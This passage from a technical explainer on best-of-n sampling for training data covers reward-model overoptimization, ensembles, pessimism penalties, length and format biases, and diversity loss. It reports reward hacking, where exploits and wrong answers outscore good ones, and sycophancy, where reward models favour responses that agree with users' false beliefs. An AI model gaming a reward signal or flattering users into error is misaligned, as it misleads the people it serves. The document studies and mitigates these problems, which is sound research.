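The correct answer is selected at n = 10 but no longer selected by n = 30. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mismatches between the labels and what people want would be another source of overoptimization.

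The curves describe only the selected responses. Gao and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on them, and none of the other best-of-n experiments in this section included that step. A training set with more exploits seems likely to produce a worse model, but these experiments don't measure how much worse.

### How much selection the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

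$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

Their argument treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all these responses relevant. Two limits then apply. A policy that moves $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever it knows. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can at best choose the best of those $2pM$. This limits the gain to

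$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

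For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ line still explained 95% for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

The evidence is therefore strong that growth is slow and roughly logarithmic, but weaker that it follows $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than the square root with noisy labels. The square root fit clearly better only for the two larger proxies when they were trained on exact labels. Each fit also uses only ten trained proxies.

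Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget $K$ near $\ln(pM)$. For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$ when n is large, so their advice amounts to

$$n \approx 2.7\,pM.$$

Ten times as many comparisons would then justify ten times as many candidates. However, the gain proven to be achievable involves $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$, which would justify only about three times as many. The extra data increases the gain only modestly in either case. If $pM$ rises from 100 to 1,000, the limit on the gain rises by 20%.

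The formula can't give a developer an actual number, because nobody knows $p$, which describes how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure. The formula still suggests that 10 to 30 candidates is a modest number. Selecting from that many uses 1.4 to 2.4 nats, which the data would support if $pM$ were only about 4 to 11. Unless comparisons carry over extremely badly, a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of them should support stronger selection.

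However, the theory can't show where quality starts to fall. The proof of the achievable gain assumes a proxy that uses the comparisons as well as possible. With such a proxy, expected quality equals the expected score, and too large a budget brings no further benefit but does no harm. Actual declines come from errors that a better estimate would have avoided. The fits also test the height of the peak rather than the n at which it occurs, so the advice on $K$ remains largely untested.

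### When wrong answers score highest

When a problem has a checkable answer, each response is either right or wrong, which makes it easier to analyse when drawing more candidates starts to make the selected responses worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one, in which the higher-scoring answer is selected.

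Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$, and a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one with probability $q$. Going from one candidate to two changes the accuracy by

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q - p = p(1-p)(2q - 1),$$

so a second candidate helps if and only if $q$ is above one half. With very many candidates, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. The two conditions together give four typical patterns:

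| | Correct answers dominate the highest scores | Wrong answers dominate the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| q above ½ | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| q below ½ | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

A reward model can therefore rank most pairs correctly and still fail at large n. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong answers have the wider spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by finding where the two expected top scores are equal:

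$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, $n^*$ is about 23 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2.

Yano and colleagues caution that $n^*$ is not the exact best n. When the two top scores really are level, the choice between them is close to a coin toss. For a policy that is right half the time, selection then has no benefit, so the best n must be lower. But the formula also overestimates the top scores, so it places the crossing too early. In the first example, it puts the crossing at 23 answers in all, but the expected top scores become level only with about 100 answers of each kind. The two inaccuracies partly cancel, which may be why $n^*$ agreed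 well with the best n in their tests on synthetic scores.

They then scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, using six leading reward models. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had the higher average score in every setting, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. This pattern predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as n grows, and it did fall in some settings.

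The stopping test applies the formula without an answer key. As candidates arrive, it fits two overlapping bell curves to their scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops if the other curve is wider and the number of candidates drawn has reached the estimated $n^*$. With a reward model that was especially easy to exploit, the test beat ordinary best-of-n on the problems where accuracy fell at large n, and it drew far fewer candidates. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more candidates kept helping.

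The test has limited use for building training data. Yano and colleagues don't let it stop before 32 candidates, because their approximations are unreliable for smaller numbers, and Meta typically drew no more than 30. The test also fails if wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, because it then labels the wrong answers as correct. It doesn't suit requests like writing a wedding speech, which have no correct and incorrect answers for the two curves to represent.

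### Using several reward models

An error in one reward model may be absent from another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tried three ways of combining their scores. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score two responses as follows, and the multiple is 0.5:

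| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.22 |

Response B has the higher mean because of one model's error. The two cautious rules choose A.

Coste and colleagues used a setup similar to Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. At 12,500 candidates, all three rules improved the gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement between raters, the improvement reached about 75%. The mean still overoptimized with these noisy labels, but the two cautious rules showed no decline.

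These percentages come from drawing far more candidates per prompt than developers use for training data. With a single reward model, that number may be well past the point where more candidates start to make the selected responses worse. At 10 to 30 candidates there is less overoptimization to prevent, so the benefit should be smaller.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, worked closer to the usual range, with 2 to 64 candidates and reward models trained on human preferences. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. For a given task and size, the resulting 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each selected the best of 16 candidates, they selected different ones more than half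 the time. Some of those choices were probably between responses of similar quality, but reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the selected responses significantly lower than the model that had selected them.

Reward models gave higher scores to each other's selected responses when they shared a pretraining run, which suggests that they also shared some errors. Consistent with this, ensembles built from different pretraining runs worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues' did. Both kinds beat a single model, but neither removed the problem completely, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. In one example, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

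Coste and colleagues report that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization for best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues find that ensembles only reduce it. The difference probably comes from the labels. When a gold model supplies the labels, the proxies' errors come mainly from their limited size and training data, and also from random label flips if noise is added. Human preference data can also contain systematic biases. Every model trained on the data learns these biases, so adding more models doesn't cancel them.

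Scores from different models are also hard to combine because each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. If one model scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others, the lowest score is nearly always that model's, and the other four have almost no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. Even then, taking the lowest score worked less well for them than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

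Five reward models as large as the policy would triple the computation for generating and scoring candidates. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving ensemble members a shared network with separate final layers, and uses the lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on weights, known as LoRA, worked better than separate final layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding, since members that share more of the network are likely to share more of its errors.

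### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A developer can also lower the scores of responses on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. This is called pessimism. In the method that Yu and colleagues call caution, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's typical responses. It predicts them poorly for unusual responses, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. Each candidate's adjusted score is

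$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, e(x,y),$$

where $e$ is the squared prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems, drawing up to 512 candidates. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct at the best n and at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
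|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 points at n = 512. Most of that gain comes from avoiding the harm of drawing too many candidates, since using the reward model alone at its best n would recover 7.8 of those points. When each method uses its best n, the penalty adds 3.3 points.

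On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model was unreliable on these problems. The result also shows that the penalty can't make up for a reward model that contributes little. Some of the improvement may come from moving badly formatted responses down the ranking. In one of their examples, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

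*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to the whole distribution of selected responses. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-tuned n can be optimal only under strict conditions on how well the policy covers good responses. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio:

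$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now grows in a straight line with its score, whereas the KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. Huang and colleagues sample from this distribution with a version of rejection sampling.

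The difference matters most for rare, extreme errors. Suppose the four answers about the sky, which score 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.3, are equally likely and together make up 99.9% of a policy's responses. The other 0.1% are an exploit that scores 10. With $\beta = 1$, the exploit's share rises to 1% under the χ² penalty and 87% under the KL penalty. Best-of-30 raises it to 3%. Without the exploit, the two penalties give similar results, and the best answer's share is 55% under χ² and 62% under KL.

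In Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n got worse as n grew, but their method didn't. However, Yu and colleagues report that the method struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n for most combinations of policy and reward model. They attribute this to the method's penalty, which treats all unusual responses alike, including the good ones.

### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This reduces the damage from small errors but does little against extreme ones. In the sky example with $\beta = 1$, if the exploit is among 30 candidates, soft best-of-n still picks it more than 99% of the time.

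The measured benefits of softening are small so far. Liu and colleagues got their best result at $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0, which is some evidence for softening, but they used it to choose responses for preference pairs. Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n by weighting all 8,192 responses to each prompt by $e^{r/\beta}$, and chose the weighting strength that gave the highest gold score. The peaks again followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with almost the same quality of fit, so softening didn't change how the gain depended on the amount of comparison data.

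Developers must also choose how much to soften. Yano and colleagues describe HedgeTune, a 2025 method by Khalaf and colleagues that sets such parameters using validation data. Those data must include a measure of quality independent of the reward model, such as human ratings or an answer key. A developer with such data can also use them to tune n directly.

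## How the reward model's biases enter the data

If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to long answers, the selected answers will on average be longer than those the policy usually writes, and SFT then trains the policy on thousands of them. This can happen with only a few candidates per prompt, far fewer than it takes for average quality to start falling.

### From a small preference to a shift in the dataset

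Take any trait that varies among the responses to a prompt, such as length in tokens. Suppose that score and trait are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and let $\sigma_T$ be the trait's standard deviation. A response that scores $z$ standard deviations above the prompt's mean then exceeds the mean trait value by $\rho\,\sigma_T z$ on average. The best of n candidates scores $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so selection changes the trait by

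$$\Delta T = \rho\,\sigma_T\,m_n.$$

With a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the selected responses lengthen as follows:

| n | Extra tokens |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41 |
| 10 | 62 |
| 16 | 71 |
| 30 | 82 |

Selection lengthens the average answer by 41 tokens here, even though length explains only 16% of the variation in score. Nobody would notice the increase in a single answer, because lengths vary by 100 tokens, but over 10,000 prompts the random variation averages out and the increase remains.

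The formula is only approximate for a trait that a response either has or lacks. For such a trait, $\sigma_T = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that have it. If 40% of a policy's responses contain bold type and the correlation between bold type and score is 0.1, best-of-16 raises the share to about 49%.

The correlation between length and score has to be measured among responses to the same prompt. Essays may be longer and score higher than answers to trivia questions, but that difference doesn't affect which essay the developer selects.

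Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this correlation for three reward models based on LLaMA-7B. They drew eight responses per prompt and found average correlations between length and reward of 0.72 for WebGPT's questions, 0.55 for technical questions from Stack Exchange and 0.67 for assistant dialogues. They also tried selecting the longest of the eight responses. That amounts to selection with a correlation of 1, so the formula predicts that selecting by reward would lengthen responses by $\rho$ times as much:

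| Data | Average tokens | Longest of 8 | Correlation | Predicted for best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 141 | 0.72 | 130 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 249 | 0.55 | 228 |
| Dialogues | 59 | 117 | 0.67 | 98 |

The values in the last column are calculated, not measured. Whatever the correlation, best-of-8 can't select a response longer than the longest of the eight candidates. PPO has no such limit, and it lengthened the WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 230.

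A weak tendency in human choices can become a strong one in the reward model's scores. In the WebGPT comparisons, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the three datasets, yet the scores of the reward model trained on them correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues followed each comparison through training and found that the reward model's predictions remained uncertain for most of them. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

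A developer can check for such shifts by comparing the winners with all the candidates, without assuming a normal distribution. Many traits are easy to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and the double asterisks that mark bold text.

### Telling bias from quality

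A correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that a reward model is biased, because a longer answer may include a step that a shorter one leaves out. One test is to compare responses of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses from before and after PPO into 20-token bands and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within the bands. The share was 53% for Stack Exchange, 27% for the dialogues and 2% for WebGPT. This test can be too strict, because if an answer improved by gaining a useful example, comparing it only with answers of its new length hides some of the improvement.

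The longest-of-8 responses provide a second check, because they should beat ordinary responses if length itself is valuable. Language models standing in for human raters preferred them 57% of the time on Stack Exchange, 52% on the dialogues and 48% on WebGPT, and only the Stack Exchange result was statistically significant. Such judges may favour length themselves, which makes the other two results stronger evidence that length adds little value. Much of the correlation on WebGPT and the dialogues therefore looks like bias.

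A more direct test is to edit only the trait. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a format feature, removed it and left the rest unchanged. They made 200 such pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time, but the actual figures were often far from 50%:

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
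|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

These win rates show the direction of a preference but not its size. If a reward model added 0.01 to the score for bold type, the bold version would win every edited pair, yet the bonus would rarely decide which of 16 quite different answers scores highest. To predict the effect on a dataset, a developer needs to compare the score difference with the usual spread of scores among answers to the same prompt.

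Equal preference is also not always the right target. A recipe, for example, is easier to follow as a numbered list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares reward models' preferences for edited responses with people's. These preferences differed by about 15% for structured responses, but by more than 50% for vague claims and jargon.

Developers can also test a reward model on pairs in which people preferred the shorter or plainer response. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a benchmark from votes on Chatbot Arena. The benchmark can reveal a preference for length or formatting, but a reward model that always favoured short, plain answers would also score well. Developers therefore also need pairs in which the longer answer is better.

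### Format under best-of-n

Zhang and colleagues first trained a baseline reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every response with bold type or lists. It still preferred bold type in 57.5% of edited pairs. They then added comparisons that favoured these features, equal to 0.7% of the data for bold type and 1.4% for lists. The new reward model preferred bold type in 83% of edited pairs and lists in 80%.

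They used this reward model for best-of-n selection with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. As n grew, the share of selected responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The nine-point rise in bold type is much smaller than the 83% preference might suggest. By the trait-shift formula, a correlation of only about 0.1 between bold type and reward would produce it at n = 16.

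Bold type and lists became more common after selection with all four reward models tested, including the baseline. Removing formatted responses from the comparisons therefore wasn't enough to stop selection from favouring them.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether selecting responses with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 increases sycophancy. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and varied n, the number of responses the reward model selected from, between 1 and 32.

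Two forms of sycophancy became less common as n grew. Fewer of the selected responses contained an answer changed to match the user's beliefs, and fewer repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the selected responses were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model selected when Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers. The reward model apparently gives higher scores both for truth and for agreement with the user, so the net effect of selection on sycophancy depends on the candidates.

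In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses to each from a policy prompted to agree with the user convincingly. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would still have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases no candidate corrected the user. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

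In direct comparisons, the reward model scored a sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates its preference for agreement, because the sycophantic response was the one a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096, while the correction was short and gave no explanation. The sycophantic response usually lost to corrections that explained the mistake, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

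More human comparisons of the same kind may not solve this, because crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

### Measurements on newer reward models

Length bias is weaker in newer reward models, and in some it has reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models with strong results on RewardBench 2 and an older one based on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's. Each grade-school maths problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). The older model did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the incorrect one, but it often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored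 the shorter incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

Fein and colleagues then scored 64 candidates for each of 512 general prompts. The within-prompt correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. If response length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, selection at n = 16 would change the average length by about 18 tokens at that correlation, compared with 127 at a correlation of 0.72. The two studies used different prompts and policies, but the difference is large enough to suggest real progress.

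Other biases remain strong. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also took questions where a reward model normally ranked the correct answer first and had the user suggest a wrong one. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, with a rate of 31% for the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

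The scores also correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled a particular language model's style, at about 0.1 on average but 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A developer who pools candidates from several models could therefore select responses in one model's style more often than their quality warrants.

### Correcting the score for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token before ranking:

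$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda L(y).$$

If the score's standard deviation is $\sigma_S$, a per-token penalty of $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_S/\sigma_T$ removes the correlation with length. In the first example, with $\sigma_S = 1$, the penalty is 0.004 per token, and selected responses are on average no longer than randomly chosen ones.

The penalty also removes any quality that came with length. In the jointly normal case, best-of-n with the corrected score keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the gain in the original score. If the original score's preference for longer answers was entirely justified, the correction loses 8% of the gain at $\rho = 0.4$ and 31% at $\rho = 0.72$.

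A developer needs to estimate the length penalty by comparing responses to the same prompt. Suppose essays average 600 tokens and score about 3, while trivia answers average 50 tokens and score about 1, and length doesn't affect the score within either kind of prompt. If the developer pools the two kinds, each token appears to add about 0.0036 points, because the averages differ by 2 points and 550 tokens. Subtracting that amount per token would cause an essay to lose 0.36 points relative to one 100 tokens shorter, even though the extra length hadn't raised its score, and selection would favour short essays.

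Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem with LOESS calibration, a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On general prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length in the pooled data from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter ones, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On maths problems, all five models favoured longer responses after calibration, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

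Even a penalty that works for length can strengthen another bias. Suppose score has a correlation of 0.4 with length and −0.2 with hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think", and that longer responses hedge more, with a correlation of 0.3. After the penalty removes the correlation with length, the correlation between score and hedging becomes

$$\frac{-0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2}} \approx -0.35.$$

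At n = 16, selection now reduces hedging by 0.62 standard deviations instead of 0.35, because the penalty falls more heavily on responses that hedge.

Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a length penalty, using four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths. At the highest strength, responses averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have missed both problems. They didn't repeat the experiment with rejection sampling, where a small n would limit the change.

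Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together, in responses that the corrected reward model selects or that come from a model trained with it.

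### Debiasing the reward model

Balancing the comparison data to reduce length bias can also remove useful information. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. For WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. For the dialogues, accuracy fell by seven points and the correlation stayed at 0.62.

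Adding comparisons worked better. Singhal and colleagues paired a response written for the prompt with one written for a different prompt, and labelled the first as preferred. This trained the reward model to favor relevant responses. The correlations between length and reward fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all three datasets. At those correlations, selection would still lengthen responses noticeably.

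Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and trained their sum to predict human choices. A second loss penalizes correlation between the quality output and the number of bold words or list items, and rewards that correlation for the format output. The developer can then rank responses by the quality output alone.

| Method | Bold preferred | Lists preferred | Average benchmark accuracy |
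|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 89% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Delete all pairs with bold or lists | 49% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53% | 85.7% |

Deleting the formatted responses removed 57% of the comparisons, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. The two-output model got its result only after Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs by format and skipped the second loss when a batch had nothing to measure, because bold type is so rare in the data that many training batches contained none. Their accuracy test excluded pairs in which only one response used bold type or lists, so it can't show whether the model now undervalues formatting where it helps.

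Fein and colleagues' method doesn't require retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations over verbose answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length one. For each new response with activation $h$, they remove the part that lies along this direction before computing the score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

With 64 candidates per prompt, this cut the average absolute correlation with length from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts. Best-of-n accuracy on maths problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. For general prompts, the direction had to be computed from similar prompts, so a developer shouldn't assume that one computed on maths problems will work everywhere.

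The method didn't work for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to favour a user's wrong answer, but also less likely to favour a correct one. The models' activations don't separate correct from incorrect agreement along a single direction.

### Checks before selection and cleaning after it

Some faults are easier to handle with rules than with scores. For example, Meta's language check on Llama 3's multilingual candidates keeps a fluent answer in the wrong language from being selected. Such a check needs exceptions, because an English request for a French translation should get a French answer, and a strict rule that the answer match the prompt's language would reject every good candidate.

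Meta applied its style rules after selection. It removed or edited examples with too many emojis or exclamation marks, but only limited the share that contained apologies. This makes sense because a model trained without any apologies might not apologise when it should.

Like the language check, a style rule keeps more prompts if the developer applies it before selection. If two of ten candidates contain emojis and the developer drops them before ranking, the expected best score falls by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Editing the selected answer afterwards also keeps the prompt, but deleting an emoji won't fix an answer whose whole tone is too enthusiastic. Neither approach changes the reward model, which may give high scores to the same style in the next round, perhaps because of a feature that no rule covers.

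### A second judge

Meta used a Llama model alongside the reward model to rate its SFT data. The Llama model rated general English examples on accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code examples on bugs and how well they met the user's intention. Meta kept any example that either model rated highly.

This rule keeps good examples that the reward model underrates, but it also keeps all those that the reward model overrates. If each judge independently approves a quarter of the examples, requiring approval from either keeps 44% of them, while requiring it from both keeps 6%. Requiring both would remove an answer whose emojis earned approval only from the reward model, but it would also discard many good answers, especially to hard prompts.

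A second judge helps most when its biases differ from the reward model's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred emojis in 87% of Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs, while FsfairX preferred them in 15%. Requiring both judges to approve a response could filter out some of the emojis that GPT-4 Turbo favours, but accepting approval from either would let them in. Both judges preferred bold type about nine times out of ten, so neither would correct the other's bias towards it. Language-model judges are also a poor check on length and vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that these were the two traits on which such judges differed most from people.

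## What selection does to diversity and to the mix of prompts

Selection can make the training set less diverse as well as shift the average response. A policy may give several kinds of answer to a prompt, and selection may keep only the highest-scoring kind. Answers to different prompts may also become more alike, for example by all opening the same way. Some selection rules take most of the training set from easy prompts and little from hard ones.

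The right baseline for measuring how selection affects diversity is a training set built by picking one candidate per prompt at random. Keeping the top response also leaves one answer per prompt, so a developer needs to know whether the top responses cover a narrower range than the random ones.

Suppose a policy answers requests for a short poem in four forms, and the reward model always ranks the forms in the order below. The best-of-n formula then gives these shares:

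| Form | Random candidate | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming quatrains | 40% | 87% |
| Free verse | 30% | 12% |
| Haiku | 20% | 0.8% |
| Limerick | 10% | 0.01% |

For 1,000 such requests, random selection yields about 100 limericks, while best-of-four will probably yield none. SFT on the winners teaches the policy to write quatrains whatever the poem is about. Its answers then become more alike, both when it answers the same request repeatedly and across different requests.

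Selection can also leave the mix of forms unchanged or make it more even. If the scores don't depend on form, each form keeps its share for any n. If the reward model reverses the ranking and puts limericks first, best-of-two gives 16% quatrains, 33% free verse, 32% haiku and 19% limericks, which is more even than the policy's own mix. Diversity falls most when the reward model gives its highest scores to what the policy already produces most often.

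### Measuring diversity

Entropy summarises how evenly probability is spread over kinds of answer. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of kinds. The poem policy has 3.6 effective forms, best-of-four cuts this to 1.5, and best-of-two with the reversed ranking raises it to 3.8. Someone has to define the kinds first, however, and researchers often use measures that need no such definition:

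| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | How many different sequences of a few words occur in a set of responses | A paraphrase counts as something new |
| Embedding distance | One minus the average cosine similarity between vectors that represent the responses | "Yes" and "no" to the same question can lie close together |
| Distinct solutions | The number of different methods, after a rule merges equivalent ones | It needs a task where a rule can recognise a method |
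| pass@k | The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts | It rises with accuracy as well as variety |

In "n-grams", n is the length of the word sequence, not the number of candidates. "Air scatters blue light more than red" and "Blue light is scattered by air more strongly than red light" share few word sequences, so an n-gram measure counts them as different answers. An embedding would place them close together. Counts of distinct items also depend on the amount of text, so a fair comparison uses the same number of responses and corrects for their length.

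### Diversity under best-of-n, SFT and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured diversity within and across prompts separately. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1. For within-prompt diversity, they measured the diversity of each post's 16 summaries and averaged the results. For across-prompt diversity, they took one summary from each post and measured the diversity of all 500 together.

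The PPO model's outputs for a single prompt were much less diverse than the SFT model's, by both distinct n-grams and embedding distance. Its outputs across different prompts were only slightly less diverse. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference in either comparison.

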